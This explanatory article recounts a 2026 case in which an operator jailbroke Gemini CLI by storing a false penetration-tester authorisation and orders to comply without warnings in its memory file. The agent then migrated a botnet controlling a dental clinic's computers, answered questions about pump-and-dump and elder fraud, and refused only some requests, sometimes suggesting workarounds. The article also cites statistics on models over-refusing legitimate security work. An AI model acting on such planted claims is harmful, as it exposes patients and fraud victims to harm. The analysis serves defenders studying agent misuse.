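# The Gemini CLI botnet case: how a Russian-speaking hacker ran an attack through Google's AI agent

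## What happened and how it became known

In March and April 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal with the online handle "bandcampro" used Gemini CLI, a Google program that lets an AI model work directly on a computer, to run a botnet of eight infected machines in a dental clinic. The operator typed requests in everyday Russian. Gemini CLI wrote the code, ran the commands and did most of the repairs when something broke, and on 23 March it moved the botnet to a new control server in about six minutes. The infected machines gave the operator access to the clinic's database in OpenDental, a program that dental practices use to keep patient records. Researchers at TrendAI, the enterprise unit of the security company Trend Micro, discovered the case because the operator had accidentally left the operation's working files open to outsiders. Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise* described the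 botnet in July 2026, two months after a first report on the same person's frauds. Nearly everything publicly known about the case comes from these two reports.

### The tools and the terms

Google released Gemini CLI on 25 June 2025. CLI stands for "command-line interface", a text window (or terminal) in which programmers type commands instead of clicking on icons. Mullen and Salva (2025) introduced the tool in *Gemini CLI* as an open-source agent that could write code, handle files, run commands and troubleshoot, and they offered anyone with a personal Google account 1,000 free requests a day. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about such tools, uses the term "terminal agents" for programs that read and write files and execute commands on the user's behalf.

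A chatbot can explain how to set up a web server, but the user has to copy each command into a terminal and go back to the chatbot when one fails. An agent such as Gemini CLI runs the commands itself. It sends the user's request to a Gemini model on Google's servers, and the model can respond with a tool call, such as a request to open a file or run a command. The program on the user's computer carries out the call and returns the result, including any error messages, to the model, which uses it to produce the next call. This repeats until the job is complete or the model needs something from the user. An agent's log therefore records the actions taken and their results, while a chatbot transcript doesn't show whether anyone followed the advice.

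A language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next unless a program supplies it again. Gemini CLI does this with a memory file, a plain text file of standing instructions. According to Google's *Provide context with GEMINI.md files*, the program collects such files from several folders, joins them and sends the result to the model with every prompt. The files usually contain instructions such as how many spaces to indent, which naming style a team prefers or what persona to adopt. The bandcampro operator kept a false claim of authorisation there, so it applied to each new session without having to be retyped.

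A skill file is also plain text, but the model reads it in full only when needed. Google's *Agent Skills* describes it as on-demand expertise. At the start of a session, the model receives only each skill's name and a short description. When a request matches a skill and the user approves, the program loads the full instructions. A company might keep one skill file for installing software on its servers and another for reviewing code. The operator's skill file described how the botnet worked.

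A botnet is a group of computers that one party controls through malicious software, usually without the owners noticing. Each infected computer, or bot, gets its commands from a command-and-control server. In the clinic's case, as in many others, each bot regularly checked the server for commands over an ordinary web connection, ran any it found and sent back the output. This helps the attacker because firewalls usually restrict incoming connections more than outgoing ones. It also makes the server the weak point, since bots that cannot reach a server sit idle. Anyone who moves a botnet to a new server has to redirect the bots to it or lose control of them.

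Spamhaus, which tracks spam and malicious software, counted 14,952 botnet command-and-control servers in the first half of 2026 (*Botnet Threat Update January to June 2026*). The botnet in this case had only eight bots, but it is of interest because of how its operator ran it.

### Gemini CLI since the case

Google no longer offers Gemini CLI, the program in the logs, to the general public. On 19 May 2026, four weeks after the last log, Lyalin and Mullen (2026) announced in *An important update* that Gemini CLI would stop serving free users and subscribers to the Google AI Pro and Ultra plans on 18 June. Its replacement is Antigravity CLI, the terminal version of Google's agent platform Antigravity. Organisations with a Standard or Enterprise licence for Gemini Code Assist, Google's coding assistant, kept their access to Gemini CLI, as did anyone with a paid API key, a secret code that lets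 a program use a service and is used to bill the key's owner.

The change annoyed open-source developers. FOSS Force's *Gemini CLI’s Short Life and Google’s Antigravity Bait‑and‑Switch* (2026) noted that the replacement is proprietary, whereas Google had published Gemini CLI's code under a licence that lets anyone inspect and reuse it. Google has nonetheless focused on the new product. Version 1.2.17 of Antigravity CLI, released on 5 October, lets Windows users confine the agent's commands to a walled-off part of the computer without administrator rights, according to Mynavi News' *Google「Antigravity CLI」、Windowsのサンドボックスを管理者権限なしで利用可能に* (2026). In November Google said it would wind down Jules, another of its coding agents, to concentrate on Antigravity, according to TechRadar's *Google kills off Jules, its AI coding agent*. As of December 2026, Gemini CLI remains available to paying customers,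 and Antigravity CLI has replaced it for everyone else.

There is no public evidence that the withdrawal was a reaction to abuse. Lyalin and Mullen attribute it to the wish for a single product in which several agents can work together, and they do not mention misuse. The change alone would not have locked this operator out, because paid keys still work and the operator held dozens of Gemini keys that TrendAI believes to be stolen. Google also kept Agent Skills in Antigravity CLI, so skill files carried over.

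### How TrendAI came by the logs

TrendAI first described the campaign publicly in May 2026, in Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona*, under the name "Patriot Bait". The researchers write that they discovered the operator's infrastructure that month and that it was exposing the full contents of the operator's working environment by mistake, but they do not explain the mistake. In their July report, they write only that they "obtained" 200 Gemini CLI session logs (elsewhere "over 200") from 19 March to 21 April 2026. A session log is the saved record of one conversation between the operator and Gemini CLI, including the actions the program took.

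TrendAI seems to imply that the logs came from the exposed infrastructure, though it does not say so outright. The times in the two reports support this reading. In May the researchers described a 16-hour working session in which the job on the control server ran from 12:42 to 15:22 UTC and the new server was up by 12:48. In July they gave the same three times for the server move of 23 March, so both reports must draw on the same record.

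This is unusually direct evidence about a crime. Malware researchers usually have to infer intent from code and network traffic, but TrendAI had the operator's timestamped requests, in the operator's own words, alongside what the agent did in response.

The logs cover only 34 days. By TrendAI's account, the operator's Telegram channel dates from February 2021 and the use of AI from September 2025, so most of the campaign lies outside them. They also record only what passed through Gemini CLI, so they would not show work the operator did by hand in another window. TrendAI evidently had other files, since the May report describes the operator's scripts and stolen credentials, but it has not published an inventory. Readers outside the company see translated excerpts and totals that TrendAI chose. Trend Micro also sells protection against attacks of this kind, and both reports end with material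 for its customers, which is some reason to treat the broader claims about a new era of crime more carefully than the log entries.

### The order of publication

The "Patriot Bait" report was out by 22 May 2026, when the technology news site The Register covered it in *A Russian speaker and jailbroken Gemini went on a hacking spree* (Lyons, 2026). The report dealt mainly with the Telegram channel and the frauds around it, and gave the server move two sentences. The botnet report came out in July, probably on the 13th. Only a weak source, Rankiteo's blog post *Google*, gives that date, but it is plausible because the news aggregator ThreatCluster had picked up the story by the afternoon of 14 July, in *AI-Driven Botnet Migration by Russian Actor in Just Six Minutes* (2026). TechRadar and Help Net Security, which both cover computer security, followed on 16 July. The Hacker News' *Russian-Speaking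 Hacker Uses Google Gemini CLI to Control Botnet* (2026), published on 20 July, names the five researchers: Joseph C Chen, Philippe Lin, Lucas Silva, Vladimir Kropotov and Fyodor Yarochkin. The Russian-language magazine Xakep covered the story the same day.

The May report dates the discovery of the infrastructure to May 2026, but near the end Trend Micro says that subscribers to its paid threat-intelligence service first heard of this research in February 2026, three months earlier and several weeks before the first log. The February notice cannot have contained everything in the public report, which includes a chatbot that the operator launched on 4 April. Perhaps TrendAI was already following the Telegram channel in February and found the exposed files later, or perhaps one of the dates is wrong. TrendAI has not publicly reconciled them. The difference matters somewhat for the clinic.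 If the May date is right and TrendAI had no earlier access, its researchers read about the infected machines after the fact. If they were already watching the operator in February, they may have known of this person before the server move, though not necessarily of the clinic.

### What the headlines got wrong

Several headline writers changed "Russian-speaking" to "Russian", including Fadilpašić (2026) in *Russian hacker turns Gemini CLI into a hacking agent, creates small-scale botnet*. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) and SC Media's *Russian hacker uses Google’s AI tool to operate botnet* both have "Russian" in the headline and "Russian-speaking" in the text.

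TrendAI has not published the hacker's nationality. Its evidence shows only that the person writes to an AI agent in Russian, which a great many people in Ukraine, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Latvia and Israel could also do. The label "Russian hacker" is also misleading because readers easily take it as a hint at the Russian state, whereas TrendAI judged in May that this was fraud for money and not an operation linked to any government. Other outlets were more careful. Xakep's *Хакер использовал Google Gemini в качестве агента для управления ботнетом* (2026) uses the Russian word for "Russian-speaking", and the summary from the security site Bleeping Computer, preserved in OffSeq's *Google Gemini CLI abused as a hacking agent, malware botnet operator*, uses the English term.

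Some headlines also misdescribed what the hacker did. In Fadilpašić's headline the hacker "creates" a botnet, and in Rankiteo's the hacker builds one in six minutes. The logs show an existing botnet being moved to a new server. The clinic's machines were reporting to an older server, firewalls and antivirus software had begun to block the connections, and the operator wanted a different arrangement. Trend Micro's July report contributed to the confusion. Its subtitle has the operator using AI to "Build and Deploy" a botnet, and its main title suggests that a break-in took six minutes, when the break-in had happened earlier. "Build" is fair for the new server's software, which TrendAI says the AI wrote, but not for the set of infected computers.

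The researchers do not say in the July report how the first infection reached the clinic's computers, when that happened, or whether an AI had any part in it. They describe the malicious program that ran on those computers and note that the operator could ask Gemini CLI for a new way to infect another machine. In the May report, they describe a remote-access tool that the operator passed off to Telegram subscribers as a cryptocurrency wallet, but nothing public connects that tool to the clinic.

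SC Media's brief, a summary of Bleeping Computer's article, places the sessions "Between May 19 and April 21", which is impossible as written; the logs begin on 19 March. TechRadar's earlier article, *A Russian hacker tricked a 17,000-strong MAGA Telegram channel*, says the operator used a manipulated Gemini for five years. The channel is five years old, but TrendAI dates the AI work from September 2025, and Gemini CLI did not exist before June of that year. Security Boulevard's *Jailbroken Gemini AI Model Supercharged Russian-Speaker’s Fraud Campaign* (2026) correctly describes a mostly manual operation from 2021 to 2025 that used AI after that. TrendAI itself confused the matter in July with a loosely worded sentence that credits AI with sustaining the online community for all five years.

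### What is not public

The operator's name is not public, and neither report gives an age or place of residence. TrendAI may know more than it has published, as security firms often keep identifying details for the police. The clinic's name and country are also unpublished, and neither report says whether its staff know of the intrusion, have cleaned the machines or have told their patients. Trend Micro writes that the operator used the botnet to access the OpenDental database, but does not say whether any records were taken.

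Neither report mentions an arrest. News about the handle "bandcampro" seems to stop in July 2026. That is weak evidence that nothing has happened since, because prosecutors charge people under their legal names and might never mention the handle.

TrendAI has released excerpts, totals and a set of technical indicators, but not the full logs. The indicators are traces that other defenders can use to recognise the same malicious software on their own networks. Another company could use them to confirm that the software exists and behaves as described. Checking how the operator and the agent divided the work, or whether the excerpts are typical of the 200 sessions, would require the full logs, and no second analysis of them appears to have come out by early December 2026. The many articles from July don't provide independent evidence because they retell TrendAI's account, sometimes by way of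 other articles.

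## Why the agent accepted the work, and what it refused

The operator lied to get Gemini CLI to cooperate. According to Trend Micro's May report, the operator claimed to be an authorised penetration tester, someone an organisation hires to break into its own systems and report the weak points. The agent accepted the claim and recorded it in its memory file. TrendAI treats this as the first step of the jailbreak, which means getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Neither report mentions an agreement between the operator and the dental clinic.

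### A claim that outlasted the session

Gemini CLI has a built-in tool for keeping such records. Google's *Memory Tool (`save_memory`)* explains that the tool adds a statement to the memory file in the user's home folder. Google's examples are a favourite programming language and the name of a current project, and an error in either would do little harm. But the tool accepts any sentence, and Google's instructions describe no step that checks whether it is true. Users can also edit the file by hand.

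The operator's claim of permission therefore went into the file just as a preference for Python would, and each new session began with it. In later conversations, the operator had the agent store standing orders to carry out requests without objections or warnings. According to Trend Micro's July report, another standing order was to save any login details the agent found without asking first. A real tester might also want to record those details for the client, so even that order would not have exposed the lie.

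TrendAI's researchers wrote in May that the AI gradually reinforced its own jailbreak. They seem to mean that the agent wrote entries into the memory file and later sessions started from those entries, so each new request for looser rules went to a model that had already received the earlier ones. This is plausible, and a stored claim may also influence a model more than one the user has just typed, because the model receives it as background. But TrendAI has not published a comparison of sessions with and without the file, so it is hard to tell how much the file did beyond saving the operator from retyping instructions.

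### The same requests from honest people

Penetration testers do much of what this operator asked for. They set up command-and-control servers, guess passwords, run commands on other people's computers and look through the files. The owner's consent makes this legal, and it is normally given in a written contract that lists the systems and the dates. A model that receives only text cannot verify that a contract exists, or that the signature is real if the user pastes one in.

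OpenAI made the same point a few weeks before the first log. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) notes that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could come from a developer who wants to fix them or from someone looking for a way into a system.

Refusing every request of this kind would fail honest users. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models already refuse legitimate security work. It used 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. Three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3) refused 12.2% of the prompts, counting evasive and watered-down answers as refusals. They refused 30.5% of prompts that contained attackers' vocabulary such as "exploit" or "payload", and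 11.2% of the rest.

The models were more likely to refuse when students said they were authorised or on the defending team, rejecting 21.8% of those prompts and 11.6% of the others. Some of that gap may arise because people explain themselves when they ask for something sensitive. But when the researchers reworded the prompts to remove the claim, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate such claims with jailbreak attempts, which often use them.

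The operator's success is compatible with this result. The study did not include Gemini, and it used single questions instead of an agent with a memory file. Even in the study, the models answered nearly four in five of the prompts that claimed permission, and a person who is occasionally refused can simply ask again.

Another result fits the case better. Whether the models refused a prompt depended largely on how close its meaning was to that of other prompts they refused. Many of the operator's requests about the clinic would have looked ordinary by that standard. The operator asked which machines were online or what files were on a particular computer, as a company's IT support staff might.

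The difficulty of checking permission explains only part of what happened. The operator also asked Gemini how much a "pump-and-dump" would earn, a fraud in which the organisers talk up the price of something they own and then sell it to the people they have convinced. Another conversation covered ways to defraud elderly people by telephone. Neither is part of a penetration tester's work, but by Trend Micro's account, Gemini answered. It could have recognised these requests as harmful without outside information, because the operator had stated the purpose.

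### Checking who is asking

If the text of a request doesn't show whether the user has permission, a company can ask for evidence from outside the conversation. On 5 February 2026, six weeks before the first log, OpenAI began a pilot that gives security professionals who prove their identity access to models that refuse less of their work. When OpenAI expanded the scheme in April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the change as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who can use the most sensitive abilities.

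The programme is now called Daybreak and has two levels. As OpenAI described them in November, the lower one covers defensive work such as analysing malware, and individuals can apply for it. They need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key for logging in. The identity check includes a government ID and the kind of customer screening that banks do, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The higher level covers penetration testing and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), and only organisations can apply for it.

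Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes a similar scheme, which has had three levels since October. Individuals can get access for defensive work by showing a photo ID and perhaps taking a live selfie. Access for penetration testing is again limited to organisations, which must support their applications with evidence such as a professional accreditation, staff certificates or a redacted report of an earlier test. The third level is for teams that test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Every level has prohibitions, including on extortion and any request with a stated malicious intent, so even the most trusted customer would not be allowed help with a pump-and-dump.

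Google's programmes came after the events in the logs. In July 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot that would give governments and trusted partners a Gemini model specialised in security. On 2 September Google launched the broader Fairwind Program, which by then had more than 650 participating organisations. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, writes that participants must limit access to employees on their internal security teams. The programme gives them software for finding and fixing flaws in code, which is useful to a hospital or a bank but does little for an independent tester whose request an ordinary Gemini model has refused.

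These checks can confirm that a passport belongs to the applicant, that a company exists and that its staff have the right qualifications, but not that a particular dental clinic has agreed to a test. For that, the companies still rely on the customer's word. OpenAI makes users responsible for doing only what they have permission to do. Anthropic requires in-house and government testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

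A verified tester could therefore still attack a system that no client had agreed to have tested. A thief could also take over a verified account. This is presumably why OpenAI requires a physical key and why Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived API keys for its defensive level on 15 December. OpenAI's application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, states that the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

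A scheme like this probably would not have stopped the bandcampro operator, who used the ordinary Gemini CLI and got a good deal of work out of it with a false statement. Identity checks would help only if the company also made its ordinary model less likely to act on unproven claims. That is easier to justify once honest testers have another way to get help with their work. It would still be hard on freelancers, because OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve their penetration-testing levels for organisations.

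### What the agent refused

The lie did not work for everything. In one session, the operator asked whether Gemini could build a program that would scan a network and spread by itself to as many computers as possible, and the agent refused. In Trend Micro's translation, the reply begins with "Even for your testbed" and includes two reasons, that the request crosses the line and that security policy forbids it.

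A testbed is a set of computers on which people can safely try things out, so the agent's reply kept to the cover story even as it refused the request. The claim of permission had apparently made some work acceptable, but not all of it. Drawing the line at self-spreading malware is sensible because a tester attacks the systems that the client has listed, while such a program finds its own targets and can escape to computers whose owners agreed to nothing. But one reply is not enough to establish whether Gemini refused for that reason. It may have refused simply because the operator had called the program an "agent-bomb".

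The agent also refused other requests, though TrendAI does not say how many. The researchers write that when the operator could not get around the safeguards, the operator gave up and moved on to other tasks. Their wording implies that the operator got around some of them.

On several other occasions, the agent refused but offered friendly suggestions for how the operator could get around the problem by hand. Such a refusal is much less effective because it gives away at least part of the method. It may still have been a real obstacle for this operator, who by TrendAI's count left all the coding and running of commands to the AI, but it would delay a skilled attacker only a little. TrendAI does not say whether the operator followed any of the suggestions, and the logs would not show it.

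According to the July report, Gemini turned down the self-spreading program and, on other occasions, suggested ways to overcome the limits manually. The Hacker News blurred this distinction by reporting that Gemini did both "at the same time". No public evidence shows that Gemini went on to help with self-spreading malware after refusing to build it.

The refusals are hard to reconcile with TrendAI's first account. In May, the researchers wrote that the safeguards of the jailbroken Gemini were "completely off". That may be accurate for the pump-and-dump conversation they were discussing, but it is not true in general, because in the July report the safeguards still took effect on some occasions. A change in Gemini between May and July cannot explain the difference, since the reports draw on at least some of the same sessions. Xakep also concluded from the July report that the operator had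 not completely bypassed Gemini's limits.

The May report also calls the operator's Gemini "abliterated", a term for a model whose tendency to refuse has been removed by altering its weights, the numbers that training produces. Doing this requires a copy of the model, but Gemini runs on Google's servers, so the operator could change only the text it received. Google's training remained intact, which helps explain why the agent could accept the tester story and still refuse a request.

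"Weakened and unreliable" would describe the safeguards better than "off". TrendAI has not published how many harmful requests the operator made or how many of them the agent refused, so we can't tell how weak the safeguards were.

### Whether Russian made a difference

In May, Trend Micro attributed the failure of the safeguards to the jailbreak and the use of a language other than English. The July report describes the operator's Russian prompts at length but does not repeat the claim that they weakened the safeguards.

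Neither report includes the comparison that would test it. The operator wrote to Gemini in Russian and also had the false claim in the memory file, so the logs alone are not enough to separate the two effects. At least one refusal was also in Russian. Help Net Security notes that the reply about the self-spreading program was machine-translated from Russian. A proper test, which TrendAI has not published, would put the same requests to the same Gemini model in Russian and in English, with and without the false claim, and count the refusals.

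The May report cites earlier research by the same company as support. In *Unmanaged AI Adoption and the Risks to Enterprises*, Hagen, Kropotov and colleagues put more than 800 provocative questions to almost 100 models and found differences between English and Russian. One model gave its location as Washington when asked in English and Moscow when asked in Russian. In another test, the model offered five options for the gender field on a form in English and twenty in Russian. Hagen and colleagues mention safeguards as one of several possible reasons for the difference in location. But these examples do not involve requests for help with hacking, so they do not show that a model refuses fewer of those requests in Russian.

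Other research on how safety varies by language has had mixed results. Government AI institutes and offices from several countries and the European Union tested two models whose weights anyone can download, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in the other nine languages than in English, with results within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest area. The tests did not include Russian, and Gemma 2 is a much smaller and older model than those behind Gemini CLI.

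The gap can be far larger for languages with less text to train on. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small Chinese model, which complied with 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian and 92% in Tajik. Russian is closely related to Belarusian but has vastly more text online, so the Russian rate would probably be closer to the English one. Language hardly mattered for GPT-5.4-mini, a recent commercial model, which refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of harmful requests in all nine language set-ups in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026).

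Russian may have helped the operator a little, but it is one of the languages that AI companies have the most text for, and none of these studies measured its effect in Gemini. The evidence for the false claim's role is better, since TrendAI found the claim in the memory file and the agent echoed it in its refusal. An English-speaking criminal could have told the same lie, so the published evidence does not support the conclusion, which readers who accept the May report's account might draw, that equally strong safeguards in every language would have prevented much of this.

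## Moving and running the botnet

The operator moved the botnet because it had begun to fail. The clinic's infected computers had been reaching the old control server through tunnels from Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic between websites and their visitors. The tunnels are a legitimate product that lets people reach a computer that accepts no direct connections. According to Trend Micro's July report, firewalls and antivirus software began blocking them, so the operator switched the infected computers to checking in over ordinary web connections. The new server also had a Cloudflare tunnel, so the change apparently affected mainly the clinic's end of the connection.

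Neither report names the security products or says whether anyone at the clinic saw a warning from them.

### The first six minutes

The operator began work at 11:36 UTC on 23 March. According to Trend Micro's May report, the operator made little progress in the first hour, trying a stolen login that no longer worked, then creating some online storage and deleting it. At 12:42 the operator told Gemini CLI to "study the C2 migration" (C2 is short for command and control). The agent read a guide to the migration, installed the server software on a rented machine and connected it to Cloudflare.

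This short instruction was enough because most of the explaining was already done. According to Help Net Security, the operator had asked the agent earlier that day to summarise the old setup in two pages of plain English. The six minutes do not include this preparation, because neither report says exactly when it happened or how long it took.

It is also unclear how much of the software existed before 12:42. In July the researchers wrote that the agent read the guide and then put together a package of server code and malware. In May they had written that it unpacked a package and corrected the code inside. In *Ошибка 502 — и Gemini сам всё исправил*, an article for the Russian site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026) also describes Gemini receiving a ready-made archive. If the May version is right, the agent spent the six minutes installing and repairing software that it may have written in an earlier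 session. That would still be useful to the operator, but less impressive than designing and writing a control server in that time.

The agent ran into several faults. The code contained the wrong location for a program it needed. The server meant to distribute the malware then returned "502 Bad Gateway", the standard error when a go-between such as Cloudflare gets no usable response from the server behind it. After the agent dealt with that, Cloudflare's own firewall blocked the requests. By 12:48 the agent had got past the firewall, Gemini had written "VICTORY!" in Russian capitals, and the new server was running.

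Faults like these are common on websites, and a language model's training data will have included many discussions of them, but they can still take a beginner an evening to fix. Administrators have long used scripts to set up a prepared server in a few minutes, but an ordinary script stops when it hits a problem its author didn't expect. Gemini CLI read the error messages and tried again, and the operator did none of this work. TrendAI doesn't compare the agent with a person doing the same job from the same guide, so it's hard to say how much time the agent saved.

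### The other two and a half hours

At 12:48 the operator had a working server, but no bots were known to be connected to it. The operator took a break, and when they returned at 14:20, the agent reported that no infected machines were connected.

| Time (UTC) | What happened | Time since the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 12:42 | The operator gives the instruction | 0 |
| 12:48 | The new server is running | 6 minutes |
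| 14:20 | The operator returns; the agent finds no bots connected | 1 hour 38 minutes |
| 15:12 | The agent identifies the cause | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| 15:22 | The operator has shut down the old server; the agent reports all bots back | 2 hours 40 minutes |

The "six minutes" in the headlines therefore covers only the first step. The whole move, from the instruction to a working botnet, took 2 hours 40 minutes. Help Net Security applies the six-minute figure only to the "initial migration", but Xakep, Antipov and the summary at the top of Trend Micro's report give it as the length of the whole procedure.

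Part of that time was the operator's break. Antipov says it lasted almost two hours, but the published times allow at most 98 minutes, or 92 if the operator first waited to see the server running. Excluding a 92-minute break, the move took 68 minutes, still eleven times the advertised figure.

The July report also gives a flattering figure for the debugging after the migration, "merely 10 minutes". That is the time between 15:12, when the agent named the cause, and 15:22, when the bots were back. Repair time normally includes the search for the fault, and another 52 minutes had passed between the discovery that no bots were connected and the diagnosis. The agent may not have worked on the problem throughout, since the operator could have been slow to answer or busy with something else.

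The cause was what engineers call a "split brain". The old server was still running, and Cloudflare was dividing traffic between it and the new one. Trend Micro doesn't explain why the new server had no bots. An even split should have sent it some of the bots' requests, so either Cloudflare was sending nearly everything to the old server or there was another fault that the researchers left out.

The published log entries show only that the victims' machines were missing from the new server's list. The Hacker News writes that the errors disconnected all the machines from the control infrastructure, but they may have been reporting to the old server the whole time. In that case, the operator could have gone back to it.

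Gemini told the operator to shut down the old server. Once the operator had done so, the agent restarted the new server and confirmed that the bots had reconnected. Neither report explains why Gemini didn't shut down the old server itself. Perhaps it had no login for that machine. The botnet came back only after the operator's manual shutdown, which appears to conflict with TrendAI's claim that the AI carried out every system command.

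Trend Micro's two reports also describe the debugging differently, apparently because they refer to different parts of the day. The May report says the operator and Gemini "debugged together", which appears to refer to the afternoon, when the agent had to work out where the bots had gone. The July report says the operator did none of the debugging, but it is referring to errors in the first six minutes, while the agent was installing the server.

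Google has since described attacks that needed less human help. In the second quarter of 2026, an AI agent did its own troubleshooting during a campaign that stole thousands of logins in under six hours, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). By November, Google had found a system that wrote and launched attacks on newly patched software without a human operator, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026).

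### Control in ordinary Russian

The operator also ran the botnet by writing to Gemini CLI in everyday Russian. Trend Micro published translations of four of the requests. The operator asked which machines were online, what files were on a doctor's computer, and whether a front-desk computer had any "interesting files". The operator also asked for a link to infect another machine. According to the researchers, the operator never typed a command directly into the control server.

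To find out which machines were online, the agent only had to query the control server, which recorded when each bot had last checked in. Questions about files could be answered only after the infected computer next checked in, but the bots did so every five seconds. The agent then reported the result, so the operator didn't need to know the command or interpret the raw output.

Criminals could run botnets without typing commands long before this case. Malware sellers often include a control panel, a page that lists infected machines and has buttons for common jobs. But a panel can do only what its developer planned for, and it has no button for finding "interesting files". Gemini had to choose commands that would find such files and then judge which results would interest the operator. Trend Micro does not say which files Gemini selected. Gemini also made its own suggestions, including one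 to put an idle bot to use.

The drawback of this convenience is that an operator who can't read the output has to trust the agent's account of it. On 23 March, the agent reported success more than an hour and a half before it reported that no bots were connected. A more experienced operator would probably have checked the list of bots before taking a break.

The four published requests are undated, and TrendAI has not said how many times the operator used the botnet. The operator may have looked through the clinic's computers every day or only a few times. It is unclear whether the botnet was still working on 21 April, when the logs end.

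### The quality of the malware

The program on the clinic's computers was a script in PowerShell, the command language built into Windows. The control server was a single Python program that also distributed the malware. Trend Micro judged that an experienced developer could have written all of it within a day, and an AI within minutes. Xakep calls the malware quite primitive.

The researchers found no obfuscation or packing in the script, so an analyst could read it directly. Obfuscation scrambles code so that people and security software have trouble understanding it, and packing compresses or encrypts a program so that scanners don't recognise it. Professional malware often uses both.

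The operation used some simple tricks to avoid notice, so Trend Micro's statement that the code had no "evasion techniques" is too strong if applied to the operation as a whole. According to the company's report, the malware gave some of its files and scheduled tasks names that looked like parts of Windows or Microsoft's OneDrive, and its web requests imitated those of a normal browser. The server's addresses were probably also meant to make the traffic look like that of a program using an AI service. The malware could also restart after a reboot, using different methods depending on whether it had administrator rights.

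The server kept its records in memory and wrote nothing to disk, which leaves investigators little to find if they seize the machine. This may not have been deliberate, since a program that saves nothing is also easier to write.

The malware's frequent check-ins made it easier to detect. A computer that checks in every five seconds makes 17,280 requests a day, and eight of them make more than 138,000. Each request looks much like a visit to an ordinary web page, so a filter that examines requests one at a time could easily let them through. Someone looking at a day's traffic would have a good chance of spotting the pattern. TrendAI advises defenders to look for this kind of regular contact, though a dental clinic is unlikely to have anyone on staff who does.

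If the estimate of a day's work is right, the agent gave the operator nothing scarce among criminals, since a competent developer could have supplied the same code. The operator could also have avoided programming by using a commercial remote-access tool, which they had already passed off as a cryptocurrency wallet. But TrendAI rates the operator as low-skilled, and someone who can't write a control server in a day probably can't repair one either. The agent's help with the faults on 23 March may therefore have been more useful to the operator than the code.

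### What the clinic stood to lose

The botnet's eight computers were valuable for what was on them and what they could reach. The operator could run commands on each one, and so could probably open most of what its regular user could, including documents, saved passwords and the clinic's patient database. A botnet this small would be almost useless for flooding websites with traffic or sending spam, for which criminals want thousands of bots.

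The number of infected machines is a poor guide to the number of patients affected. Dental practices normally keep one shared database that staff open from several computers, so a single infected machine at the front desk may give access to every patient's record.

Open Dental, the company behind the database program, lists in *SoftDent Conversion* (2026) what it imports when a practice switches from SoftDent, a competing product. The list includes patients' names, contact details, ages and Social Security numbers, which Americans use for tax and credit. It also includes their insurance plans, prescriptions, medical conditions, clinical notes and payments, and the practice's employee records. The American Dental Association's *What is the Dental Record?* adds birth dates, employers and notes of conversations about the risks of a proposed treatment. These lists show what such records can hold,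 but a particular clinic may leave some fields empty, and practices outside the United States would not have Social Security numbers to enter.

A criminal could use a name, birth date and Social Security number to apply for credit, or insurance details to bill for treatment that never took place. Patients can't change their medical history after a break-in the way they can change a password. Records with ages and insurers would also have been useful for the telephone fraud against elderly people that the operator discussed with Gemini, though neither report connects the clinic's patients with that plan.

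Even one dental practice can hold records on thousands of people, as an unrelated breach suggests. In February 2025, attackers broke into Absolute Dental, a Nevada company with more than 50 practices. The breach affected 1,223,635 people, or a little under 24,500 per practice. The exposed data included Social Security numbers, passports, diagnoses and insurance details, along with payment information for a smaller group, according to the news site teiss. The average is only a rough guide to the clinic in the logs, whose size is unknown.

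Absolute Dental also needed months to establish the damage, even though it knew it had been attacked and was investigating. When it notified the US health department in May 2025, it gave a placeholder figure of 501 people because it did not yet know the real number, according to HIPAA Journal's *Absolute Dental Confirmed Data Breach Affecting Over 1.2 Million Individuals*.

No public account shows what, if anything, the bandcampro operator took from the clinic. Trend Micro writes that the operator used the control server "to control eight computers in a dental clinic and access their OpenDental database". This could mean that the operator read patient records or only that they were able to. Xakep and Antipov wrote only that the new setup made access possible. None of the three mentions a copied database, a ransom demand or patient data for sale.

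TrendAI may be able to answer the question, because if the operator viewed patient records through the agent, the logs probably contain parts of them. Those records would also have passed through Google's servers, where the model runs. If the operator saved any of them among the working files that were open to outsiders, people other than TrendAI's researchers could have found them.

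## Three text files and the problem of takedowns

According to Trend Micro, the knowledge needed to run the botnet fit into three plain-text files totaling about 5 KB, or at most about 800 words of English. Its researchers think files like these will make botnets easier to copy and harder to shut down.

### What the files were for

The memory file held the operator's standing instructions, including the false claim of authorisation. The skill file explained how the botnet's control server worked, how bots connected to it, how to add another computer and keep the malware running on it, and how to deal with known faults. The migration guide listed six steps for restoring the operation on a different server. With these files, a new session could take over the botnet without any other information about it.

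Companies write similar documents, often called runbooks, so that a colleague can restart a system when the person who built it is away. An AI agent can read the steps and carry them out, so this operator didn't have to remember how the server worked or even understand it.

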